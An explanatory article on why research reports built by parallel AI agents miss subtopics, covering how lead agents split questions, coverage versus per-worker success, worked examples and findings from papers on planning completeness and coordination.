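# Missing subtopics in research answers assembled from parallel AI agents

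## How a question is divided among agents, and what a coverage gap is

A deep research system is an AI system that answers a question by searching many sources on its own and writing a long report with citations. These systems are built on large language models, which generate text and can also operate software tools such as a web search. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. Some deep research systems use a single agent throughout, while others split the question among several agents that search at the same time and then merge the findings into one report.

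When a question is split among agents, a subtopic may be assigned to none of them. This gap is hard to see because every agent may still do its own part well, and the finished report reads just as smoothly without the subtopic. A single agent can also overlook a subtopic, so a gap in a parallel system's report does not by itself show that the split caused it.

The lead agent reads the question, divides it, assigns the parts and usually merges the results. Many papers call it the orchestrator, and some developers' pages call it the coordinator. A worker, or subagent, researches one part. The lead agent gives each worker instructions, called a brief, and the part of the question that the brief assigns is the worker's scope. The split, or decomposition, is the division of the question into scopes. Synthesis is the step that merges the workers' findings into a report.

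### Anthropic's Research feature, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design of Research, a feature that lets its Claude models search the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected sources.

When a user submits a question, the lead agent assesses how complex it is and decides which tools to use, how many workers to create and what each should do. It saves this plan to a memory outside its context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. The system cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a plan kept only there could be lost partway through the job.

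Anthropic's engineers instructed the lead agent to match the number of workers and tool calls to the difficulty of the question. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten workers. The lead agent decides for itself how to divide the question.

The lead agent then writes a brief for each worker. According to Anthropic, each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Its engineers at first let the lead agent write short instructions, such as a single line about the semiconductor shortage, and found that workers misread them or repeated one another's searches.

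A brief matters a lot because each worker has its own context window, and the workers run in parallel and cannot coordinate. A worker researching photography cannot see what the others are doing, so it cannot notice that no worker was assigned music.

A worker has considerable freedom within its scope. The engineers prompt it to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them. After each search, it assesses the results, looks for gaps and refines the next query. Anthropic describes search as essentially compression. A worker may read many pages, but it returns only a condensed set of the most important findings to the lead agent, so most of what it reads never enters the lead agent's context.

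The lead agent waits for every worker in the current set to finish and cannot steer any of them in the meantime. It then synthesises the results and decides whether the question needs more research. If so, it can create more workers or change its strategy, and the cycle repeats. Once the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the findings and the draft report to a separate citation agent, which locates the passages in the source documents that support the report's claims. The user then receives the report with its citations.

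Developers build systems this way for speed and capacity. By Anthropic's account, running workers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, and the parallel system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. However, multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for developers, adds that parallel agents can explore a larger search space than one agent can cover. Searching more doesn't necessarily mean answering more of the question, since three workers can read three times as much as one and still read only about the visual arts.

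Developers can now build somewhat different teams. In *Coordinator pattern*, a guide on Anthropic's developer platform, Abrams (2026) gives the lead agent a top-tier model and no search tools. Workers on a cheaper model do all the web reading, and the lead agent can send a follow-up message to a worker that has already reported. In OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook*, an agent asks the user two or three clarifying questions before the research begins.

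A lead agent without search tools has only the user's wording and what the model learned about the field in training to go on when it divides a question, because no worker has reported yet.

### Coverage and local success

Let T be the set of items that a full answer to the question needs. Suppose the lead agent creates n workers. For each worker i from 1 to n, let Sᵢ be the set of items within its scope and Rᵢ the set of items it reports. For any sets A and B, |A| is the number of items in A, A ∩ B is the set of items they share, and A ∪ B is the set of items in A, B or both.

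The local success of worker i is the share of its own scope that it reports:

local success = |Rᵢ ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

Coverage is the share of the full answer that the workers report between them:

coverage = |T ∩ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)| / |T|

The two formulas have different denominators because local success measures a worker against its brief, while coverage measures all the workers together against the question. T does not appear in the formula for local success. If the lead agent forgets a subtopic, the forgotten items stay in T and coverage falls, but every worker's local success stays the same.

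Now suppose that workers report only items within their scopes, so that each Rᵢ is a subset of Sᵢ. The pooled reports are then a subset of the pooled scopes, and the part of T that the reports contain is a subset of the part of T that the scopes contain. Dividing by |T| gives an upper limit:

coverage ≤ |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)| / |T|

The right-hand side is the share of T that the lead agent assigned to at least one worker. The lead agent sets this upper limit on coverage when it writes the briefs, before any worker has run a search. Better search tools, stronger workers and longer reading can raise coverage only up to that limit. Some missing items were in no worker's scope, while others were in at least one scope but no worker reported them. Only the first group results from the split.

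The limit holds only if workers report solely on what they were assigned, and real workers do not always do so. A worker researching AI in photography will come across film, and if it reports what it found, coverage can rise above the limit. Developers set clear task boundaries to stop workers from duplicating one another, and these boundaries presumably make such finds rarer.

A second round of research adds the new workers' scopes to the pool, which raises the ceiling if those scopes contain items of T that the earlier ones lacked. In the Research design, a second round can start only after the lead agent has reviewed the first findings and judged them insufficient.

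The coverage formula still makes two simplifications. It counts only what the workers return, so the finished report's coverage will be lower if the synthesis drops some of their findings, and higher if the lead agent adds correct items from the model's memory. It also assumes T is known, but nobody knows T in a running system. People who evaluate these systems approximate it with a reference list of what a full answer should contain.

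### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user asks for a report on AI in the creative industries, a term with a fairly settled meaning in British policy. A parliamentary briefing by CREAATIF, a research project on generative AI and creative work in which The Alan Turing Institute took part, describes industries that originate in individual creativity, skill and talent, ranging from software and computer games design to music, film and the performing arts. Suppose the full answer has ten subtopics: digital art, graphic design, photography, music, writing, film, the performing arts, computer games, software and architecture. Each needs ten facts, so T has 100 items.

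The lead agent creates three workers and assigns them digital art, graphic design and photography. Each worker finds nine of the ten facts in its scope, so its local success is 90%. Together they report 27 of the 100 facts, so coverage is 27%. The report contains nothing on music, writing, film or the other four subtopics.

The three workers could find at most 30% of the facts, because their scopes hold 30 of the 100. Of the 73 missing facts, the workers missed three and the lead agent never assigned the other 70. Perfect workers would have raised coverage by three percentage points, while adding a fourth worker on music, no better than the others, would have raised it by nine.

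The choice of these ten subtopics affects the coverage figure. Excluding software and architecture as outside the question would leave 80 facts and put coverage at about 34%. Music, writing and film would still be missing, and few definitions of the creative industries exclude them.

Now suppose the lead agent keeps three workers but divides the whole field among them. One takes digital art, graphic design and photography; another takes music, writing and film; the last takes the remaining four subtopics. Each worker has the same capacity as before and again returns nine facts. The table compares the narrow split with the broad one.

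| Subtopic | Facts needed | Narrow split: facts reported | Broad split: facts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital art | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Graphic design | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Photography | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Music | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Writing | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Film | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Performing arts | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Computer games | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Software | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Architecture | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 27 |

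Coverage is 27% in both cases, but local success is lower under the broad split. It falls to 30% for the first two workers, who each find nine of 30 facts, and to 22.5% for the last, who finds nine of 40. A developer who graded workers by local success alone would therefore prefer the narrow split, even though it leaves out seven subtopics. Better workers or more time could in principle raise coverage to 100% under the broad split, but only to 30% under the narrow one.

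Ten workers with one subtopic each would avoid the choice between narrow and thin coverage, but they would cost more. Abrams found that every worker has a fixed setup cost, and that dividing the same work into more and narrower briefs raised the total cost.

The creative-industries case also appears as a sample question in jc-aiwiki's *official exam guide*, which despite its title is an unofficial summary for people who want to qualify as Claude architects. In the question, a research system's report on AI in creative industries covers digital art, graphic design and photography but misses music, writing and film, although each worker did its assigned task correctly. The summary's answer is that the lead agent split the topic too narrowly. Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect* FAQ confirms that the company has an exam guide but does not include the question, so the attribution to Anthropic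 depends on the wiki. The sample question was written for teaching and doesn't show how often real systems fail like this.

### A real run with a missing item

Abrams reports an actual case in which the question was narrow enough for anyone to write out T in full. He asked a team of agents about the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States. For each park, the team had to find the entrance fee for a private car and whether visitors needed a reservation in peak season, then verify both on the park's official pages, for a total of twenty facts.

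The workers verified all twenty. But the model had listed the parks from memory, and it put Kings Canyon, which is twelfth by area, in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains. In the notation above, the scopes held eighteen items of T and two items outside it. If the verification was correct, local success was 100%, while the ceiling and the coverage were both 90%. Abrams comments that the facts were audited but the question decomposition was not.

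He also ran a single agent on the same question, using the lead agent's model and a demanding standard of verification. It made the same mistake about the same park. An unchecked list was therefore enough to cause the error, even without dividing the work among agents. This was one run on one question, so it cannot show how common the error is in either design. It does establish that agents in a real system can fully cover their assigned scopes while the answer still misses an item, and that the omission alone is poor evidence against parallel agents.

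### What counts as a coverage gap

A coverage gap is a subtopic that a full answer needs but the report lacks. Several other faults resemble it, but evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Thin treatment is the closest to a coverage gap, and total coverage cannot distinguish the two. In the table, both reports contain 27 of the 100 facts, but one has seven coverage gaps and the other has none. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to calculate coverage for each subtopic. Coverage of music, for example, is 0% in the narrow report and 30% in the broad one. Three facts on music may be too few to be of much use, but they let the reader know that music is part of the question, so the reader can ask for more. The line between a thin subtopic and a missing one is a matter of convention. For most purposes, a report lacks the subtopic if it mentions music only once, in a list of affected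 industries, with no finding about it.

A coverage gap is an omission, while a wrong claim is something the report states that is false or out of place. The coverage formula does not count wrong claims, because the intersection with T removes whatever does not belong to the answer. A report can therefore be free of errors and cover 27% of its subject, or cover all of it and be full of mistakes. Researchers in information retrieval likewise measure recall, the share of the relevant material that a search returns, separately from precision, the share of the returned material that is relevant.

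The park run had both faults. Kings Canyon's entry was out of place, and Great Smoky Mountains was missing. The missing park is harder to notice because the answer has no statement or citation about it for a reader to check. A reader can check the citation for Kings Canyon's entrance fee, but the fee may be correct, in which case the check won't show that the entry is out of place.

Finally, a system may leave something out of a report on purpose and tell the reader. The effect on coverage depends on who set the limit. Suppose the system asks a clarifying question before it starts, as in OpenAI's design, and the user answers that only digital art, graphic design and photography matter. T then shrinks to 30 items, the same 27 facts give 90% coverage, and the absence of music is not a fault. If the system instead narrows the question itself and states at the top of the report that it has left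 out music, writing, film and the rest, T still has 100 items and coverage stays at 27%. The user still lacks most of the answer but knows which parts to ask for.

A gap is silent when neither the report nor the system's status messages disclose it. To be useful here, a disclosure has to name the missing subject. A general remark that the report is not exhaustive is equally true of a report with one minor omission and one missing seven of its ten subtopics, and a reader could not learn from it that music, for example, was left out.

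## How the plan leaves a subtopic out

The lead agent has to interpret the question, list the parts of the subject, decide how many workers to create and group the parts into scopes before it can write the briefs. It may do all of this in a few lines of text, and it can leave out a subtopic at any of these steps.

### From the question to the list of scopes

The table gives five invented plans for the creative-industries example, which has ten subtopics of ten facts each. Each plan has a different fault. The ceiling is the upper limit on coverage defined earlier.

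| Fault | Scopes the lead agent writes | Subtopics in no scope | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of a broad term | Digital art; graphic design; photography | Music, writing, film, performing arts, computer games, software, architecture | 30% |
| List written from memory | Eight scopes with one subtopic each | Performing arts, architecture | 80% |
| Convenient number of workers | Digital art; photography; music; film | Graphic design, writing, performing arts, computer games, software, architecture | 40% |
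| Headings at different levels | Digital art; graphic design; photography; "other creative industries" | None | 100% |
| Plan built around the available sources | Images; music; software | Writing, film, performing arts, computer games, architecture | 50% |

A narrow reading of the question does the most damage here. A model may associate creative AI mainly with image generators, and once the lead agent treats the question as one about images, it can divide that smaller subject well. All three headings are correct, and together they make up a recognisable field, the visual arts, so the list looks complete. The lead agent may leave out the other seven subtopics even if it could recognise them. Models are better at judging whether an item belongs to a category than at listing the category's members, and the same model would probably classify music as a creative industry immediately if asked.

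*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) locates the exact steps at which research agents make errors. In a small example of this kind of omission, the agent in one annotated run listed an incomplete set of fruit and later committed to an unsupported conclusion about bananas. The paper traces some failures to considering too few candidates within an otherwise relevant line of search.

When the lead agent writes the list from memory, the missing subtopics may have little in common. The agent interprets the question broadly enough but leaves out whatever the model doesn't recall, as happened in Abrams's national-parks run. The model also can't recall a line of work that began after its training, which is a particular problem for a question about AI. A search for the term "creative industries" might have turned up a ready-made list, such as the one in the CREAATIF briefing, but a lead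 agent that plans before any agent searches can't use it.

The number of workers can also determine the length of the list. Anthropic's lead agent creates fewer workers for questions it judges simple, so if it underestimates a question, it will have only a few scopes to assign. Four workers can cover ten subtopics if the lead agent combines them, but if it gives each worker a single subtopic, it leaves out six. With n workers on one subtopic each and m subtopics of equal size, the ceiling on coverage is n/m, which is 40% in the table.

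Some researchers use the same number of sub-questions for every question. *Search for Coverage* (2026), a paper on training search tools to find material on all parts of a question, prompts a model for ten sub-questions that together "fully cover the scope of the report request". *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (Xie, Laban and colleagues, 2024) asks for around twenty. If a subject has fifteen parts, a model limited to ten sub-questions must combine some parts or omit them. A program can easily count the sub-questions, but the count doesn't show whether the model combined parts or omitted them.

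When headings are at different levels, the report can miss subtopics even if every subtopic has a worker. In the table, three workers each have one visual-arts subtopic, and the fourth has everything else. If each worker returns nine facts, as before, the report contains 90% of the facts needed on each visual-arts subtopic and about 13% of those needed on the other seven combined. If the fourth worker spends all its effort on music and film, the report omits writing, the performing arts, computer games, software and architecture, although the ceiling was 100%. A developer who checked only that each subtopic came under some heading would approve this plan.

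In the last row, the system has access to an image archive, a music database and a code repository, and the lead agent assigns one worker to each. Every worker will find something, but film has no database and therefore no worker. The exam guide that jc-aiwiki summarises describes a research system with a similar weakness. Its coordinator assigns web search to one agent, document analysis to another and synthesis to a third. Because this divides the work by activity rather than by subject, coverage depends on which queries the search agent writes, unless the coordinator also lists the subtopics.

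A lead agent that ignores what the other agents can do may assign work that none of them can complete. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner called AOP, whose instructions describe every available agent to the lead agent and direct it to tailor the sub-tasks to their abilities. In one of the paper's examples, a search agent may give a poor answer if asked for the melting points of tin and copper at once, so the lead agent should write a separate sub-task for each metal. With an open question, however, the lead agent can also make every sub-task solvable by leaving out any part that no agent handles well.

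Different faults can produce the same plan. The lead agent might choose digital art, graphic design and photography because it read the question narrowly, because it had only three workers or because its best source was an image archive. A developer can't identify the cause from the list of scopes, but the repair depends on it. For example, if the lead agent interpreted the question as being about images, allowing more workers does little good because it may just add illustration and animation.

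### Why later steps seldom restore the subtopic

Workers can't see one another's briefs, and they may not see the user's question. According to jc-aiwiki, a worker doesn't automatically inherit the lead agent's context, and a brief on AI in photography may not mention that the user asked about the creative industries. Even if the brief quotes the whole question, the worker has no reason to think no one was assigned music, since another worker might well be researching it.

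Suppose the photography worker opens an article on AI and copyright, and half of the cases in it concern musicians. Those cases fall outside the worker's assignment, so if it follows instructions, it will leave them out of its summary. The lead agent then never receives the evidence that might have alerted it to the missing subtopic.

In some systems, ordinary software carries out the plan. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal AI agents in which a model writes a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and a scheduler that follows fixed rules runs the tasks. The scheduler can respond to a task that fails, but it has no error to report when the model leaves a task out of the graph. A person can at least inspect the graph. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers using current frameworks often end up with a nominal orchestrator that does most of the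 reasoning internally and never produces a breakdown of the work that anyone could verify.

Scoring sub-tasks one at a time can't reveal a missing one either. AOP includes a small model that predicts how well a given agent will answer a given sub-task. If the lead agent omits a necessary sub-task, the scores of the others stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore added a separate component, the detector, which compares the whole set of sub-tasks with the user's query.

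In Anthropic's Research design, the lead agent has the best chance of noticing and filling the gap, because it has both the question and the findings and can create more workers. However, it reviews the findings with its original interpretation of the question still in its context. If it took "creative industries" to mean the visual arts, three thorough sets of findings on the visual arts will look like a full answer. A worker may happen to pass on a source that lists the other industries, and the lead agent may then correct itself, but the workers' briefs give them no reason to look for one.

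### Closed tasks and open questions

The planner can derive the parts of a closed task from its wording. Li and colleagues tested AOP on questions such as how much more a BMW X5 costs than a Tesla Model 3. The answer requires two prices and a subtraction. If the planner leaves out one of the prices, the omission becomes apparent because the agent doing the subtraction is missing a number.

When a question is open, no step fails if a subtopic is missing. For example, a system can finish a report on AI in the creative industries without mentioning music. The question doesn't list its parts, so the planner has to find them elsewhere, and knowledgeable people may disagree about what they are.

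Even a question with a single correct answer can have parts that the planner must discover. The national-parks question gives only the number of parks, so a planner can check that its list has ten without noticing that one is wrong.

The guide that jc-aiwiki summarises recommends a fixed sequence of steps for predictable reviews. For open-ended investigations, it recommends mapping the structure of the subject before planning, then adapting the plan as findings come in.

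*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent splits tasks that are about as closed as possible. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems of the form (a op b) op (c op d), where each "op" is an operation such as addition. The correct split has three steps, which for (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) give 8, then 7, then 56. The researchers compared two versions of the agent, one that split the problem and one that answered in a single step. They also measured delegation fidelity, the share of the known sub-results that the agent's split recovered.

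The planner's fidelity was 1.00, and it never used too many or too few steps. The single-step version scored 0.37, close to the one third it would get for producing only the final result. Both versions gave the correct final answer every time. The reported N of 40 appears to cover both versions on the same 20 problems, which leaves about 20 runs for the planner. With so few runs, a planner that made a mistake on one problem in ten would still have about a 12% chance of making none.

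The experiment shows that a current model can write out a complete split when given the structure. If the planner had dropped steps even here, we could not expect it to divide a research question properly. But the brackets in each problem already mark where to divide it, so the planner never had to discover a part or decide whether something belonged. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence that the same model would include music in a report on the creative industries. Chen and colleagues describe their results as probes of a mechanism on a controlled chain of arithmetic, and they leave evaluation on realistic workflows to future work.

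Results from one set of research questions may not carry over to another either. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts the failed runs of search agents by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of the failures began during exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, the figure was around 6%, and more of the failures came later, when the agent was putting the answer together. BrowseComp's figure is higher presumably because its questions give the agent less indication of where to look. Both benchmarks ask questions with short, checkable answers, and the runs don't involve dividing a report among workers, so the 78% is not an estimate of how often a lead agent omits a subtopic.

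### Studies that score the completeness of a split

Li and colleagues explicitly require that a query be split completely, meaning that the sub-tasks together include all the necessary information from the user's query. They also require non-redundancy, meaning that no sub-task is irrelevant or repeats another, and solvability, meaning that each sub-task can be fully resolved by at least one agent working alone.

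They first put these requirements in the lead agent's instructions, but in their initial experiments more than 15% of queries still had incomplete or redundant splits. They then added the detector, a language model with its own prompt. It extracts the key elements of the query, checks that at least one sub-task addresses each, and suggests corrections. In the prompt's example, a plane that can carry 300 passengers flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns at 75% capacity. The plan has a sub-task for each flight and another for the total, but none mentions the 300 passengers, so the detector should call the plan incomplete and propose adding the number.

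The researchers had a language model mark each split as complete or incomplete. It marked 82.2% of the splits by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as complete, compared with 96.9% of those by AOP. Redundancy was rare in both, at 1.4% and 0.7%, so GPT-4o's planning errors were much more often omissions than repetitions. Removing the detector from AOP lowered its accuracy on a test set of 292 numerical questions from 43.7% to 36.6%, or by about 21 questions. Removing either of the other components they tested lowered accuracy less. Some of the drop may be due to redundancy or other faults in the plan, since the detector checks for more than missing information.

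These figures are useful because they measure the plan itself, not the finished answer. GPT-4o left something out of more than one split in six, even though the definition counts only information from the query. Newer models may well do better. The larger problem in applying the result to research reports is that the detector compares the plan with what the user wrote. Its prompt directs it to important elements such as numbers and nouns. In the creative-industries question, those elements are "AI" and "creative industries", and a plan for digital art, graphic design and photography loosely addresses both. To find the gap, the detector would have to work out which fields "creative industries" includes, which is the step the lead agent got wrong.

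*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a similar omission among its six categories of planning error. The category applies when an agent that plans one step at a time stops before solving the task, or when an agent that writes the whole plan at once leaves out a required sub-task. A language model uses a reference plan to judge whether this has happened. Such a benchmark can catch an omission that the user's wording would not reveal, provided that the person who wrote the reference plan thought of the missing part.

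Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for omissions in commercial deep research systems. They split each query into its requirements and checked whether any action in the system's visible record addressed each one. A system looking for jobs might ignore the user's request for full-time work. The share of requirements that no action addressed was 4% for OpenAI's system, 11% for Qwen's, 18% for Perplexity's, 19% for Gemini's and 28% for Salesforce's.

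Those shares are probably higher than ordinary users would see. Zhan and colleagues picked 75 of the benchmark's 100 queries because two other research agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. They also had to reconstruct most of the records from what the products' web pages displayed, so a requirement that a system handled out of sight could count as neglected. Still, the results suggest that deep research systems sometimes overlook things the user explicitly asked for. The study doesn't measure how often they overlook subtopics the user left unstated, and it doesn't separate systems that split the work from those that don't.

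The 2024 study by Xie and colleagues went beyond the user's wording. It examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using passages found by a search. The researchers chose 200 complex, open questions and had GPT-4 write about twenty sub-questions for each. GPT-4 then classed each sub-question as core if a full answer needed it, background if it could serve as context, or follow-up if a full answer could do without it. It also judged which sub-questions three commercial engines had addressed in their answers. You.com covered 42% of the core sub-questions, Bing Chat 49% and Perplexity 54%.

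The researchers also checked the passages retrieved for each answer. For 45% to 61% of the core sub-questions an engine left unanswered, it had retrieved no relevant passage. For the rest, it had retrieved something relevant but didn't use it. A low coverage score can therefore come from the search or the writing, even when no plan is involved. The answers were also only about 300 words long, which left little room to cover every core sub-question.

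In a separate test in the same study, Xie and colleagues built their own system and used the core sub-questions to search for and rank passages. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a basic version 73% of the time. The figure was 58.5% when they gave the system only a definition of a core sub-question and had it generate its own. Supplying the list therefore helped more than telling the system to make one, although the better result also reflects a change in how the system searched.

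The reference list is a weak point because GPT-4 wrote it without searching. The coverage figures would be too high if GPT-4 forgot a necessary sub-question, since no engine could lose marks for omitting it, and too low if it included sub-questions that a good answer doesn't need. People also disagreed about which sub-questions were core. When five annotators classified 200 sub-questions, they matched the majority view about 75% of the time on average. For a question about why natural gas prices had risen, some considered the current level of gas reserves essential, while others saw it as background.

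### Planning errors in the records of agents' work

Researchers have also sorted the errors in deep research agents' step-by-step records, but some of the resulting lists have no obvious place for a subtopic that the planner never included. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives three types of error for deep research tasks. An agent may neglect contradictions between its sources or rely too heavily on a few of them, make claims that its evidence doesn't support, or drift away from the user's instructions as it works. An agent that plans three visual-arts scopes and carries them out faithfully makes none of these errors.

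The same researchers do count completeness, along with factual grounding and consistency, among the things a good report needs. It has no error type of its own, perhaps because they derived their categories by examining sampled records of what agents did. A reader can find a contradiction the agent ignored by comparing two of its sources, and can find an unsupported claim in its report. But a missing subtopic may not appear in the record at all, so the reader would have to think of it independently. Their list of errors for the simpler task of searching for particular facts does include stopping too early, but that task specifies what the agent still has to find.

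*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types under reasoning, retrieval and generation. Generation accounted for more than 39% of the failures, retrieval for more than 32%, and reasoning for the rest. The paper concludes that current agents struggle less with understanding the task than with integrating evidence, verifying it and planning robustly.

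The finding about understanding may understate how often the plan goes wrong in ordinary use, because the benchmark the team built for the study makes the task easier to understand. Seven experts rewrote queries they considered too brief, adding explicit guidance on matters such as the report's length and the disciplines it should cover. A lead agent that receives only "AI in the creative industries" has to work out the disciplines itself, and a narrow reading is most likely with short queries like this.

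## How material is lost between and inside the workers' scopes

Even if the lead agent lists all ten subtopics of the creative industries and assigns each to a worker, the report can lack material that a full answer needs. Some of the missing material lies on the border between two workers' scopes or concerns how one subtopic affects another. The rest lies within a single worker's scope, but the worker stopped before finding it or left it out of the summary.

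### Duplicated work and borderline matters

Anthropic's one-line briefs about the semiconductor shortage did not clearly separate the workers' scopes. One worker researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. Anthropic says vague briefs lead to both duplicated work and gaps, and this run probably had both. The three workers covered only two topics, and a full answer would presumably also need the years in between and the other industries that ran short of chips.

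The coverage formula counts an item once, however many workers report it. Three workers who each report nine facts contribute 27 facts to the answer if there is no overlap, but only 18 if two of them report the same nine, even though the workers do the same amount of work in both cases.

Duplicated work can improve some measures of efficiency. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate an idealised speedup by dividing the total number of steps all agents take by the number on the longest path through the job. Suppose the lead agent takes five steps and three workers take ten each at the same time. The total is 35 steps, the longest path is 15, and the speedup is about 2.3. Removing a worker that only repeats another's searches lowers the speedup to about 1.7, even though the answer loses nothing. Wu and colleagues point out that redundant workers can inflate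 the ratio, so they report it alongside answer quality and token use.

A lead agent can reduce duplication by telling each worker where its scope ends, but strict boundaries can leave a subject unassigned. Voice cloning, for example, lets a studio generate speech in an actor's voice, and it matters to the performing arts, film and computer games. Suppose the performing-arts brief covers theatre and dance and leaves screen work to the film worker, while the film brief covers how studios make films and leaves the treatment of performers to the performing-arts worker. Both workers will skip an article about film actors' cloned voices, even though each brief is sensible on its own.

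Suppose two neighbouring workers decide independently whether to take up a matter on the border between their scopes, each with probability p. Both take it up with probability p², neither does with probability (1 − p)², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p). Raising p therefore makes omission less likely but duplication more likely.

| Briefs | p | Both workers cover it | Exactly one covers it | Neither covers it |
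|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict borders | 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Loose borders | 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Loosening the borders between workers' scopes turns gaps into duplicates, and tightening them does the reverse. If two workers decide independently whether to cover a topic near the border, each with the same probability p of covering it, exactly one of them will cover it at most half the time. Real workers probably do worse, because they often run on the same model with similar briefs and so tend to make the same decision.

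The lead agent can avoid both faults by putting voice cloning in the film brief and excluding it from the performing-arts brief. But it can do this only for borderline topics it has thought of in advance.

Duplication usually does less harm than a gap, since the material at least reaches the report. But it takes effort that a worker could have spent on the rest of its scope, and it is weaker confirmation than it seems. The method in *Explore Before Committing* starts several searches from different hints, then has another agent combine the results. That agent is warned against relying on a majority vote, because searches that followed similar evidence may repeat the same wrong answer. According to *Argus* (2026), when systems run the whole question many times in parallel and choose among the answers, their gains level off once new runs retrieve evidence that earlier runs already had.

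### Effects of one part of the subject on another

Dividing a subject into n scopes creates n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five scopes form ten pairs. Each pair is a possible relation between two parts of the subject, and a worker assigned one part has no instruction to study its effect on the other.

Suppose one worker covers photography and film, and another covers music and the performing arts. Suppose also that film studios have started replacing commissioned scores with AI-generated soundtracks. The film worker reports that studios are spending less on music. The music worker reports that composers' incomes are falling and discusses streaming, the possible cause covered in most of its sources. Both findings are correct, but readers of the report don't learn that the studios' savings are part of the composers' losses.

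The lead agent could sometimes make the connection during synthesis. If the film worker reports that a quarter of films no longer have a commissioned score, and the music worker reports that composers earn 40% of their income from film, the lead agent can estimate that composers have lost about 10% of their income, assuming all films paid alike. However, the music worker has to condense what it read and doesn't know about the studios, so it may leave out the 40% as a minor detail. The connection may also need evidence that no worker has searched for, such as a survey of screen composers. The lead agent would then have to notice the gap and start another round of research.

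These relations between scopes lower the maximum coverage that workers can reach by keeping to their briefs. The earlier examples had ten facts for each of ten subtopics and none about relations between them. If four of the ten pairs of scopes matter and each needs five facts, the full answer has 120 facts. Workers who found all 100 facts within the five scopes, but none of the 20 about relations, would cover 83% of the answer.

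The number of relations that cross a border also depends on how finely the lead agent divides the subject. Ten subtopics have 45 pairs.

| Workers | Subtopics per worker | Pairs within one scope | Pairs split between two scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 3, 3 and 4 | 12 | 33 |
| 5 | 2 each | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 each | 0 | 45 |

Many of these pairs will be of no interest, and a worker with both film and music may still fail to connect them, but it will at least have the evidence on both in one context. If each subtopic has its own worker, every pair is split between two workers.

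Dividing the subject differently only changes which relations span more than one worker's scope. If the split were by issue, one worker could study employment across all the creative industries and might well connect the studios with the composers. But another worker would have copyright, and neither would be assigned the effect of copyright law on employment.

For some questions, none of this matters, because each part can be answered separately. In one of Anthropic's tests, the user asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The parallel system found the answers by dividing the work, while a single agent searching step by step failed. A worker can list one company's board without knowing another's. Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and says most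 coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel. A question about AI in the creative industries falls in between, because much of what happens in each industry can be understood without looking at the others, but not all of it.

Organisational researchers described the same fault in human teams long before AI agents existed. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that people who organize work concentrate on dividing the task and improving the individual parts, and give too little attention to putting the parts back together. When they try to integrate the work, they communicate too little because people find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, and specialists have particular trouble explaining things to specialists in other areas. Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, recommends their paper as a corrective to textbooks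 that deal almost entirely with motivation, since highly motivated people often fail to coordinate. The parallel with AI agents is an analogy and doesn't show that models fail for the same psychological reasons, but it suggests that better or more diligent workers would not be enough to solve the problem. Human specialists can also ask each other questions, which most AI workers in these systems can't do.

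### OrchBench and missing transfers

When the planner knows that one part of the work depends on another, the plan can include a transfer of information between them. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models plan these transfers. Each test starts from a graph of subtasks, with an arrow from one subtask to another if the second needs the first one's result. The model assigns each subtask to an agent and states which results the agents should pass to one another and how much of each to keep, since each agent has limited context.

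A simulator then works through the plan by fixed rules, without running any agents. If the same agent does both subtasks, it can reuse the result directly. If different agents do them and the plan includes a transfer, the receiving agent gets the result, minus any quality lost in compression. If the plan omits a necessary transfer, the simulator records a missing transfer and multiplies the quality of that input by 0.5.

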